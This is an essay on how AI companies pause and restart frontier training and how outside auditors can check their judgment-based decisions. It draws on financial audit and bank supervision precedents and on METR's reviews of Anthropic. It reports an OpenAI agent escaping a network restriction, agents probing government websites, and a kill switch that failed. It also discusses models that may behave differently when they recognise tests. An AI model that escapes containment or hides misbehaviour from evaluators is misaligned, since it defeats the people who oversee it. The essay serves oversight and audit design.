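On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as described by 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the run about two and a half hours after that.

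Under a rule OpenAI described in August, staff were "expected to pause the activity" if they could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, they stopped the run about two hours late. They may have classed the alert as less serious, or tried to stop the run sooner and failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch did not work. Because the rule set a time limit, an auditor with the records could check whether staff had followed it.

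OpenAI paused the training of its latest models on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company could honestly meet this condition after a day or a year, since the only test is its own confidence.

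OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of about six days, but did not tell the public until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training without internet access, which had caused the trouble. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that frontier training would stay offline until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient to restore that access.

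The restart still depended on OpenAI's own assessment. Outside evaluators who had found separate weaknesses in its internal systems had not verified the repairs by late October. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the mechanism works reliably, it will be much faster than two and a half hours.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced another training pause by early December, apart from the delay to one model's early training that it mentioned in November.

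### The pauses compared

| Question | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was in writing beforehand? | A duty to halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards | No public rule that clearly required a pause | A 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts |
| What did the company decide during the pause? | New requirements for the largest run | Which environments needed a filter or a review | To keep frontier training offline |
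| Who set the bar for restarting? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What did it cost? | "Great cost", with no total, and delays to research | Several weeks of some training | About six days of training |
| When did the public learn of the restart? | Four days later, for the largest run | When the company first disclosed the pause | 22 days later |

The costs are hard to estimate. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who thought OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the July incident, a figure that excludes the value of the lost time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this expense continues after the pause.

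### Did a soft criterion bind?

There is a good case that people at OpenAI and Anthropic can decide to stop work because of a worry. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger, though no single score had triggered the slowdown. Anthropic discarded three days of training because of strange notes in a model's code, months before the summer's incidents. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and told the public about it. Mowshowitz praised this, though he thought the underlying problem was much deeper.

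A less flattering reading is that companies stop when an incident embarrasses them. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July incident, but testing continued. The September pause came within hours of bad news about government websites. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) observes that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

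A pause after a public incident is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its reputation might well pause too. Suppose a sincere company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time. An observer who thought the company 50% likely to be sincere should raise that only to 60% after it pauses. Now suppose the sincere company would pause 30% of the time after an internal warning that nobody outside knows about, and the cynical one 3% of the time. A pause in that case should raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

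Anthropic's decisions in February and April, though smaller, are therefore more encouraging than anything either company did in the summer. OpenAI's caution over Astra falls somewhere in between, because it followed an internal finding but came less than three weeks after the Hugging Face incident became public, when a careless release would have been unusually embarrassing.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thinks companies still lack serious preventive controls. The pauses were not very predictable or verifiable. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted what would let its largest run restart, and for three weeks in October the public did not know that training had resumed.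 TechRadar reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that AI developers have no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" that appears in training, so outsiders depend largely on what each company chooses to tell them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people inside the companies also want something firmer. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Their main request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed it, and both companies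 endorsed it within hours.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the letter and added that next time companies should act before anything goes badly wrong. The letter may have encouraged Anthropic to pause, but OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the July incident, probably before the letter appeared.

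Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the reasoning behind the letter, that a laboratory that slows down alone will lose too much ground to its rivals. Two companies did pause without any agreement, but this doesn't refute that reasoning. They stopped only part of their work, for a matter of weeks, and their summer pauses probably overlapped, so neither gave the other much of a lead. They would find it far harder to pause a major training run for six months while a rival continued.

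Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the whole field. It writes that pacing across the field should be "legible and verifiable". Pacing within a company should be too, because its rivals have little reason to stop with it if outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise such a system. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or submit their models to a shared auditor and all pause if any model fails. The law could also require them to test for dangerous capabilities and pause if they found any. Developers could resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. All the pauses of 2026 resembled the voluntary version, except that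 each company chose its own threshold for resuming.

### What a restart criterion should contain

A company can write most of the rules for restarting training before it needs them, even though it cannot foresee every failure. The draft below covers a pause after a confirmed safety failure, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. When the company announces a pause, it lists which models and activities have stopped and which continue.
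2. Before engineers test their repairs, the company writes down what results would justify a restart. It can raise this bar at any time. It can lower it only with a written reason and the agreement of someone who is not responsible for the waiting run.
3. Engineers fix the fault that caused the pause and search for similar ones. If they find another serious fault, they fix it and repeat the search.
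4. Staff test the stop mechanism on several running jobs without warning. Every job must stop within one minute.
5. Someone outside the training team makes the decision, after reading any objections. If nobody decides, the work stays stopped.
6. Work resumes in stages, with the most dangerous permissions last. The company specifies beforehand what would make it stop again.
7. Within three working days of restarting, the company publishes the date, the conditions it met and any it waived.

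Under the second clause, OpenAI could still have written its August requirements after the July incident, as long as it finalized them before it knew which ones its systems could pass. It could have kept technical details secret and given an auditor a dated copy of the requirements.

The search in the third clause matters because one known fault often means there are others. OpenAI's agents attacked the few services that still connected its training systems to the outside and found weaknesses in almost all of them. A team that had repaired only the fault from 20 September would have missed those weaknesses.

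The fifth clause is consistent with the earlier suggestion that a reviewer's veto should expire unless someone renews it. A veto may rest on an unconfirmed concern that could turn out to be mistaken. After a confirmed failure, the company already knows that something is wrong, so the passage of time alone is no reason to restart.

A pause prompted by an expert's unease is harder to end, because there may be no fault to repair. The company could run directed tests for a fixed period, then ask the expert and several new testers to try the model again without telling them whether it had been changed. If the unease persisted and nobody could explain it, a named executive would have to choose between extending the pause and openly overriding the concern. The company should then state in the restart notice that the concern was still unresolved, because readers would otherwise assume it had found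 and fixed the problem.

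## What an auditor can check when the standard is a judgment

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to resume training once it was "confident" in its safeguards. An auditor can't measure confidence, but could check whether the company followed its own procedure, whether its judgment was reasonable on the evidence it had, and whether that judgment turned out to be right.

A company can follow its procedure and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI did so when it launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025, and it soon admitted that the decision was wrong. It is harder to say whether the decision was reasonable, given good test results and a vague complaint. A company can also decide carelessly and get lucky, and an auditor who looked only at outcomes would praise it.

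| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | The rule as it stood before testing, the log of flags, dated decision records and private interviews with staff |
| Was the judgment reasonable? | Everything the decision-makers saw, and independent experts to assess it |
| Was the judgment right? | The model itself, evidence of how it behaved after launch, and usually a lot of time |

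Company accounts also depend on judgment, and financial auditors have worked out ways of checking the procedure and the reasoning behind them.

### Working papers that a stranger can follow

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1215*, an auditor's working papers must let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

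Auditors must keep fuller records where they relied more heavily on judgment. They must keep evidence that contradicts their final conclusion and records of how they resolved disagreements. A team member who still disagrees at the end should document that. The auditors must finish the work and the reviews before they release their report, and then have 14 days to assemble the file. After that, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. If someone later doubts that the auditors did some of the work, a spoken explanation is not enough.

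These rules govern the auditors' own papers, but an AI company could apply them to its launch decisions. A safety researcher from another company should be able to learn from the file who objected, what happened next and why the company launched the model, although even a complete file doesn't show that the decision was sound. The rules also distinguish between finishing the work and filing it, so a busy team could organize its papers after a launch, but it should write down its reasons beforehand.

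### Was the judgment reasonable?

A bank that has lent $100 million might estimate that its customers will fail to repay $3 million. Nobody can verify that figure yet, but an auditor can test the bank's method and data, make a separate estimate, and check any repayments since the accounts closed. If the auditor's own range is $2 million to $5 million, the bank's figure is reasonable, even if the losses eventually reach $6 million.

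An auditor could check whether a launch decision was reasonable by giving the file to ten outside experts without telling them what the company decided or how the model later behaved. If nine would have held the model back, releasing it was probably unreasonable, but if they split evenly, either choice was defensible. Hiding the outcome matters because warnings look much clearer to people who know a launch went badly.

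A company could still take advantage of every doubtful case. Suppose it faced ten decisions on which the experts split evenly, and released the model every time. A company with no bias either way would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that. The auditor could detect a bias from these ten decisions without showing that any one of them was wrong. A company that claimed to resolve doubts in favour of safety should have released the model in fewer than half of such cases.

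Accountants have also had to decide how far to trust a numerical cut-off. Many companies used to assume that an error of less than 5% was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the American securities regulator, the SEC, accepts the 5% rule as a first step but calls the percentage "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". A smaller error may still matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an illegal transaction. It would probably also matter to investors if a company deliberately kept its errors just below the threshold.

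This approach would suit AI launches. If a new model endorses false beliefs in 0.2% more conversations than the old one, the increase matters more when most of the affected users are in distress, or when the person who called it negligible gets a bonus for launching on time. An auditor can look for such circumstances even when numbers alone can't settle the question. But people can use judgment to excuse large errors as easily as to catch small ones. In financial reporting, managers often argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial, for example because profits were unusually low that year, and the SEC generally defers to them.

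### Warnings that a company may not survive

Auditors must also add a "going concern" warning to their report if they have serious doubts about whether a company can stay in business, and later events can test that judgment.

American auditors give many of these warnings. The *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023) counts 1,816 companies that received one for the 2022 fiscal year, or 24.3% of those that filed annual reports. Most must have survived the following year, since far fewer than a quarter of American public companies go bankrupt in a year. Even if 5% had gone bankrupt and auditors had warned all of them, about four in five of the warned companies would have survived. Some of the warnings were also fairly routine. About 87% of the finance companies that received one were special purpose acquisition companies, shells that must usually buy a business by a deadline or return their investors'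 money.

British auditors seem to have missed most large company failures. The Audit Reform Lab at Sheffield University studied the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and found that three in four had received no going-concern warning in the year before. *Pay and performance*, by Brackley and Leaver, adds that EY, one of the four biggest audit firms, had warned about only 20% of the collapsed companies it audited, while smaller firms averaged 17%.

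The American and British figures cover different companies, so they don't combine into a single error rate. A mistaken forecast also doesn't always mean the audit was bad. A warned company may survive because the warning led it to raise money, and an unwarned one may fail because of something that happened after the auditor signed. But auditors need only serious doubt to give a warning, so a 75% miss rate is hard to explain by bad luck. A going-concern warning can frighten lenders and annoy the client who pays the auditor's fee, which gives the auditor a reason to stay quiet. An AI company's auditor would face the same temptation.

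### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners don't depend on the bank for their fee, and they have legal authority to demand changes. Under the CAMELS system, American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and also give it an overall rating. The management rating is largely qualitative, and all the ratings are confidential.

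Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It depended on large uninsured deposits from technology companies and was badly exposed to rising interest rates. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the state regulator closed the bank the next day. *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, concludes that examiners had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did see problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

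The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* traces the delay through the letters that examiners sent to the bank:

| Date | What examiners did |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Told the bank that it needed "significant efforts" on risk management, but rated management 2, or satisfactory |
| April 2020 | Criticised an immature risk function and kept the 2 |
| May 2021 | Described managers as reactive and kept the 2 |
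| November 2021 | A new team reported six liquidity problems and considered a downgrade, but put off the annual rating to gather more support |
| May 2022 | Found the board's oversight, the risk programme and internal audit all inadequate |
| August 2022 | Lowered the management and overall ratings to 3 |
| November 2022 | Issued a first formal finding on interest-rate risk, after noting weaknesses in three yearly examinations |
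| March 2023 | The bank failed before they had completed a downgrade for that risk |

The new team was reluctant to reverse a rating that colleagues had given only months earlier. Examiners also let strong profits offset their worries about management, and gave the bank credit for progress even when it was still well short of the standard. The review calls their approach "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence in a culture of consensus. According to the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank had 31 unaddressed warnings about its safety and soundness when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

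The reviewers knew the outcome, which makes the examiners' hesitation look worse. But the letters are damning even without hindsight, because the examiners repeatedly described serious weaknesses while still calling the management satisfactory. An auditor of AI companies could guard against this by worsening its overall conclusion whenever two audits in a row find the same weakness, unless it explains in writing why it should not.

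### The case for narrower supervision

American regulators are moving away from qualitative supervision. On 19 May 2026 the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal and state financial regulators, proposed tying CAMELS ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that the change would narrow the management rating and reduce its influence on the overall rating. The Federal Reserve revised its ratings for large institutions in a similar direction in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) reports that two of the regulators have also proposed limiting formal criticisms to material financial risks or substantive legal violations, but had not finalised this by June.

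Supporters of the proposal want less subjective, more consistent ratings. In a statement quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2026), Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the proposal was meant to shift emphasis from a bank's process for managing risks to the risks that materially affect its finances. Soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed, testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) similarly argued that examination had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks.

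The bank's history supports both sides of the argument. Its managers seemed more concerned with answering examiners' findings than with managing the risks, and the examiners underrated a fairly plain financial danger. But the examiners also noticed weak management years before it did visible damage, and they held off on downgrading the bank because its finances looked good. Giving financial condition even more weight could delay the next downgrade. The equivalent mistake for AI companies would be to let strong benchmark scores or tidy paperwork cancel out a serious concern, so an auditor should report on the scores, the paperwork and any serious concerns separately.

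### How much access is enough?

Two proposals from January 2026 set out how much outsiders should see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for people who test models:

- At the first level, evaluators can question the model, read its reasoning and switch off its safety filters. They get basic information about its training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
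- At the second, they can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and read detailed descriptions of the company's test methods.
- At the third, they have full access to the model's internal workings, the company's complete test reports and more than 20 days.

The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the second level now without much security risk.

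More access of this kind helps an evaluator judge whether a company was right about a model. It helps much less in judging the company's procedure, because none of the three levels expressly includes minutes, logs of objections or interviews with staff. Without these, an evaluator who fully understood the model could still be unaware that someone had tried to stop its release.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "assurance levels" that cover the company as well as its models:

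| Level | Time | What auditors see of decisions | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Limited information on decisions about one system, and interviews about who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, and interviews across several departments | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
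| 3 | Several years | Any decision, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word, so the second is the lowest level at which they could really check a qualitative criterion. One conclusion that Brundage and colleagues imagine an auditor reaching at the second level is that the company followed its "release gate", the check it requires before a launch. They thought the second level would be practical by the middle of 2026 and the two highest not before 2027. They also recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between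 audit firms and AI companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry group, describes a "holistic review" in which outsiders check whether a developer's judgment was reasonable by examining how it reasoned from its test results to a decision. They look for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The forum accepts that reviewers who only read documents will learn how a company intended things to work, but little about how its safeguards perform under stress.

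### An audit of one launch

Suppose a company has released a new version of its chatbot under a written qualitative criterion, and its log contains 60 flags from testers. An auditor with the second level of access could check the launch in six steps.

The auditor, not the company, picks 20 of the 60 flags at random. If the company had ignored five flags, the sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time, but if it had ignored only one, the sample would miss it two times in three. So the auditor should also read every flag that a tester marked as serious, and with only 60 might as well read them all.

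The auditor traces each flag to a decision by looking for the original conversation, any further tests, the answer and the name of the person who gave it. This reveals any flags that nobody answered. The auditor then works backwards from the launch approval to the evidence it cites, to find any unsupported claims.

The auditor should compare the dates written on documents with the times in system records. Suppose the model went live at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the answer to a serious flag is dated Monday. If system records show the file was created on Tuesday afternoon, the company launched first and found its reasons later. The auditor should also check how long people spent on the evidence, because someone who approved a 186-page safety argument four minutes after receiving it probably didn't read it.

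**The auditor interviews dissenters privately.** The auditor chooses whom to see, and includes people who have left the company. Managers don't attend or learn what anyone said. The auditor should also interview some people who supported the launch, because otherwise anyone who saw the list of interviews would know who had objected.

**Look for flags missing from the log.** The auditor collects objections from the interviews and from internal messages, then checks how many are in the log. If 12 of 15 are there, the log probably contains about 80% of all objections, so

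estimated total = 60 × 15 / 12 = 75,

and about 15 are missing. This assumes that an objection in the log is no more likely than any other to turn up in the auditor's search. In practice a tester who was too nervous to use the log may also have avoided writing messages, so the true number could well be higher. At OpenAI in April 2025, this step could have shown whether any objection raised in the Slack channel about sycophancy should have been in the formal record.

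**The auditor can compare past judgments with outcomes.** The auditor lists earlier flags, forecasts and overrides, and finds out what happened afterwards. Before each launch, the company should have defined what counts as a bad outcome and how long to wait for one.

| Step | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the flags | A habit of ignoring flags | A single buried flag |
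| Trace to decisions | Unanswered flags and unsupported claims | A thorough answer that is wrong |
| Compare times | Reasons written after the launch | A decision that managers made privately and then justified on time |
| Interview dissenters | Pressure, and objections that people made aloud | Anything that staff are afraid to say |
| Search for missing flags | Selective record-keeping | Objections that left no trace |
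| Compare outcomes | Forecasts that are usually wrong | Rare errors, and harm that nobody connected with the model |

The first five steps mainly test procedure, and an auditor could complete them without having an opinion about the model. To assess whether the judgment was reasonable, the auditor could give the completed file to the blind panel of experts. A company that planned to deceive its auditor could defeat several of these steps at once, for example by moving sensitive conversations to private phones. Detecting this would take at least the third level of access, and perhaps a whistleblower.

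### How long a record has to be

Comparing judgments with outcomes sounds like the most decisive test, but it is very slow. Suppose that a company's launches go badly wrong at some constant rate *p*, independently of each other. The chance that *n* launches in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who sees only good launches can rule out a failure rate of *p*, at the usual 95% confidence, once that chance falls below 5%:

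| Failure rate to rule out | Launches needed, all without a failure | Time at one launch a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Just over a year |
| 10% | 29 | About two and a half years |
| 5% | 59 | About five years |
| 1% | 299 | About 25 years |

If one launch failed, the auditor would need 93 launches instead of 59. Over five years the models, testers and managers would probably all change, so the early launches would be weak evidence about the current ones. If the failure in question is a catastrophe, a rate of 1% per launch would be far too high, and 25 years of good launches would barely rule it out. The record also shows only how often the company wrongly released a model, not how often it wrongly stopped one.

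An auditor can build up a record faster from smaller judgments. If a manager repeatedly gives a 70% chance that further tests will confirm a fault, and the true rate is 50%, the auditor would need about 40 forecasts to have a good chance of noticing the error. A company that scored several forecasts for each launch could have that many within a year. Blind trials with deliberately faulty models are quicker still, because the company can run dozens in a month.

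Companies could also pool their records if they agreed on what counts as a failure. Five companies that each launched once a month would together reach 59 launches in a year. But the combined record would show only their average failure rate, which could conceal one careless company among four careful ones.

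## What outside reviewers of AI companies have found

METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are probably the best public record of outsiders checking an AI company's qualitative judgments. They cover risk reports rather than launch decisions, but both require someone to decide whether the evidence supports a judgment such as "very low".

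| Review | What METR saw | Did it agree that the risk was low? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal papers and interviews | Yes | The model might reason badly without obvious signs |
| March 2026 | An unredacted report and other materials | Yes | Tests might miss bad behaviour if the model recognised them |
| May 2026 | The public report and some non-public materials | Yes | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
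| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | The report came nowhere near ruling out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews | Yes | Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, but its reasons for agreeing became steadily less flattering.

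### The first four reviews

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared sample data from its tests and an internal team's critique of its argument. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it, a question every auditor of a launch decision should ask.

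An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original problems no longer appeared. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which METR found small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. METR warned that its methods would not yet be reliable if a developer tried to game a review.

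In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic revised its report between 11 February and 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and told readers to rely on its review of the first. This is good practice because a company could otherwise fix its argument after criticism and give the impression that the argument had always been sound.

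The May review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 employees had been picked at random and had all said no, up to 18% of Anthropic's staff could plausibly have said yes.

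METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Based only on Anthropic's evidence, METR "would likely disagree with the report's conclusion". Anthropic planned another revision in response.

In the March review, METR also gave some weight to the weeks Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before a launch has no such evidence. METR completed all five reviews after Anthropic had either released the models or said it had no plans to release them, so nobody knows what METR would have advised beforehand, though it might well have advised waiting in the case of the May review.

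Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of 20 October "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious. The right to veto also weakens the public record, because readers might never hear of a blocked review.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This kind of agreement will not last long, because the main reason for it disappears as models become more capable.

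### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR had far better access for the November review. It had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

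METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for this, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes as having two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
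2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted findings. Although the threshold she describes contains the figure 2, applying it requires someone to choose a measure of progress, pick a period for comparison and judge what caused the change. It is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can audit a threshold that depends on judgment.

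In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, which was much less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

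METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Anthropic's reading is defensible, because its best estimate was below the threshold and it had a reason to think the true figure was even lower. The choice of baseline could also favour the company. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress, but METR's later assessment compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that was relatively slow for Anthropic in part. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

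The case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends more on its wording. The first condition covers progress that the company merely expects, and the second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's results for October, three months after the date in dispute, give an idea of how large that uncertainty is:

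| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| The overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the July estimate was about as uncertain as the main October one, and the plausible values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a best estimate of 1.97 implies about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought 1.97 was probably too high, but even a best estimate of 1.8 would imply about a 25% chance. Either probability should probably trigger an early warning, since such a warning is meant to come before anyone is sure. But the threshold as Cotra describes it does not specify how likely the doubling has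 to be.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, raising the rate to only about 1.7 times by itself. If the total reached 2 with AI's share still at 80%, that would satisfy a rule that overall progress must double with AI as a plausible main cause, but not a rule that AI alone must double it.

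Cotra thinks that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR published its assessment, and her argument includes a rough consistency check. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if AI doubled the overall pace, Anthropic must have been improving its algorithms two or three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally,

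speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work),

so AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because the easiest discoveries come first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This fits her estimate surprisingly well, but the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

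In early November Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but the disagreement about the threshold still matters because a company that waits until it is certain loses most of the benefit of an early warning. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it even then, because outsiders cannot otherwise rely on it.

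METR's access let it see that the odds of Anthropic having crossed the threshold were nearly even, while a reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was below it. But METR published this nearly four months after the date it concerned, and even with the private figures it could only call a crossing "plausible". An auditor can show that a company described a close judgment too confidently, but cannot settle a question that the rule leaves open. Anthropic could make the next audit much more conclusive by naming the baseline period and stating how likely a doubling of progress must be for the threshold to count as crossed, such as 25%.

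### What Anthropic removed from the November findings

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that important evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe.

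The public got the headline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers can check some of the benchmark analysis behind that figure, but they have to trust METR on several other points:

- METR believes that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its reasons.
- METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out.
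- The benchmark results allow anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. Readers cannot tell how far the hidden evidence narrows that range.
- Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous. An equally honest team might have interpreted it differently.

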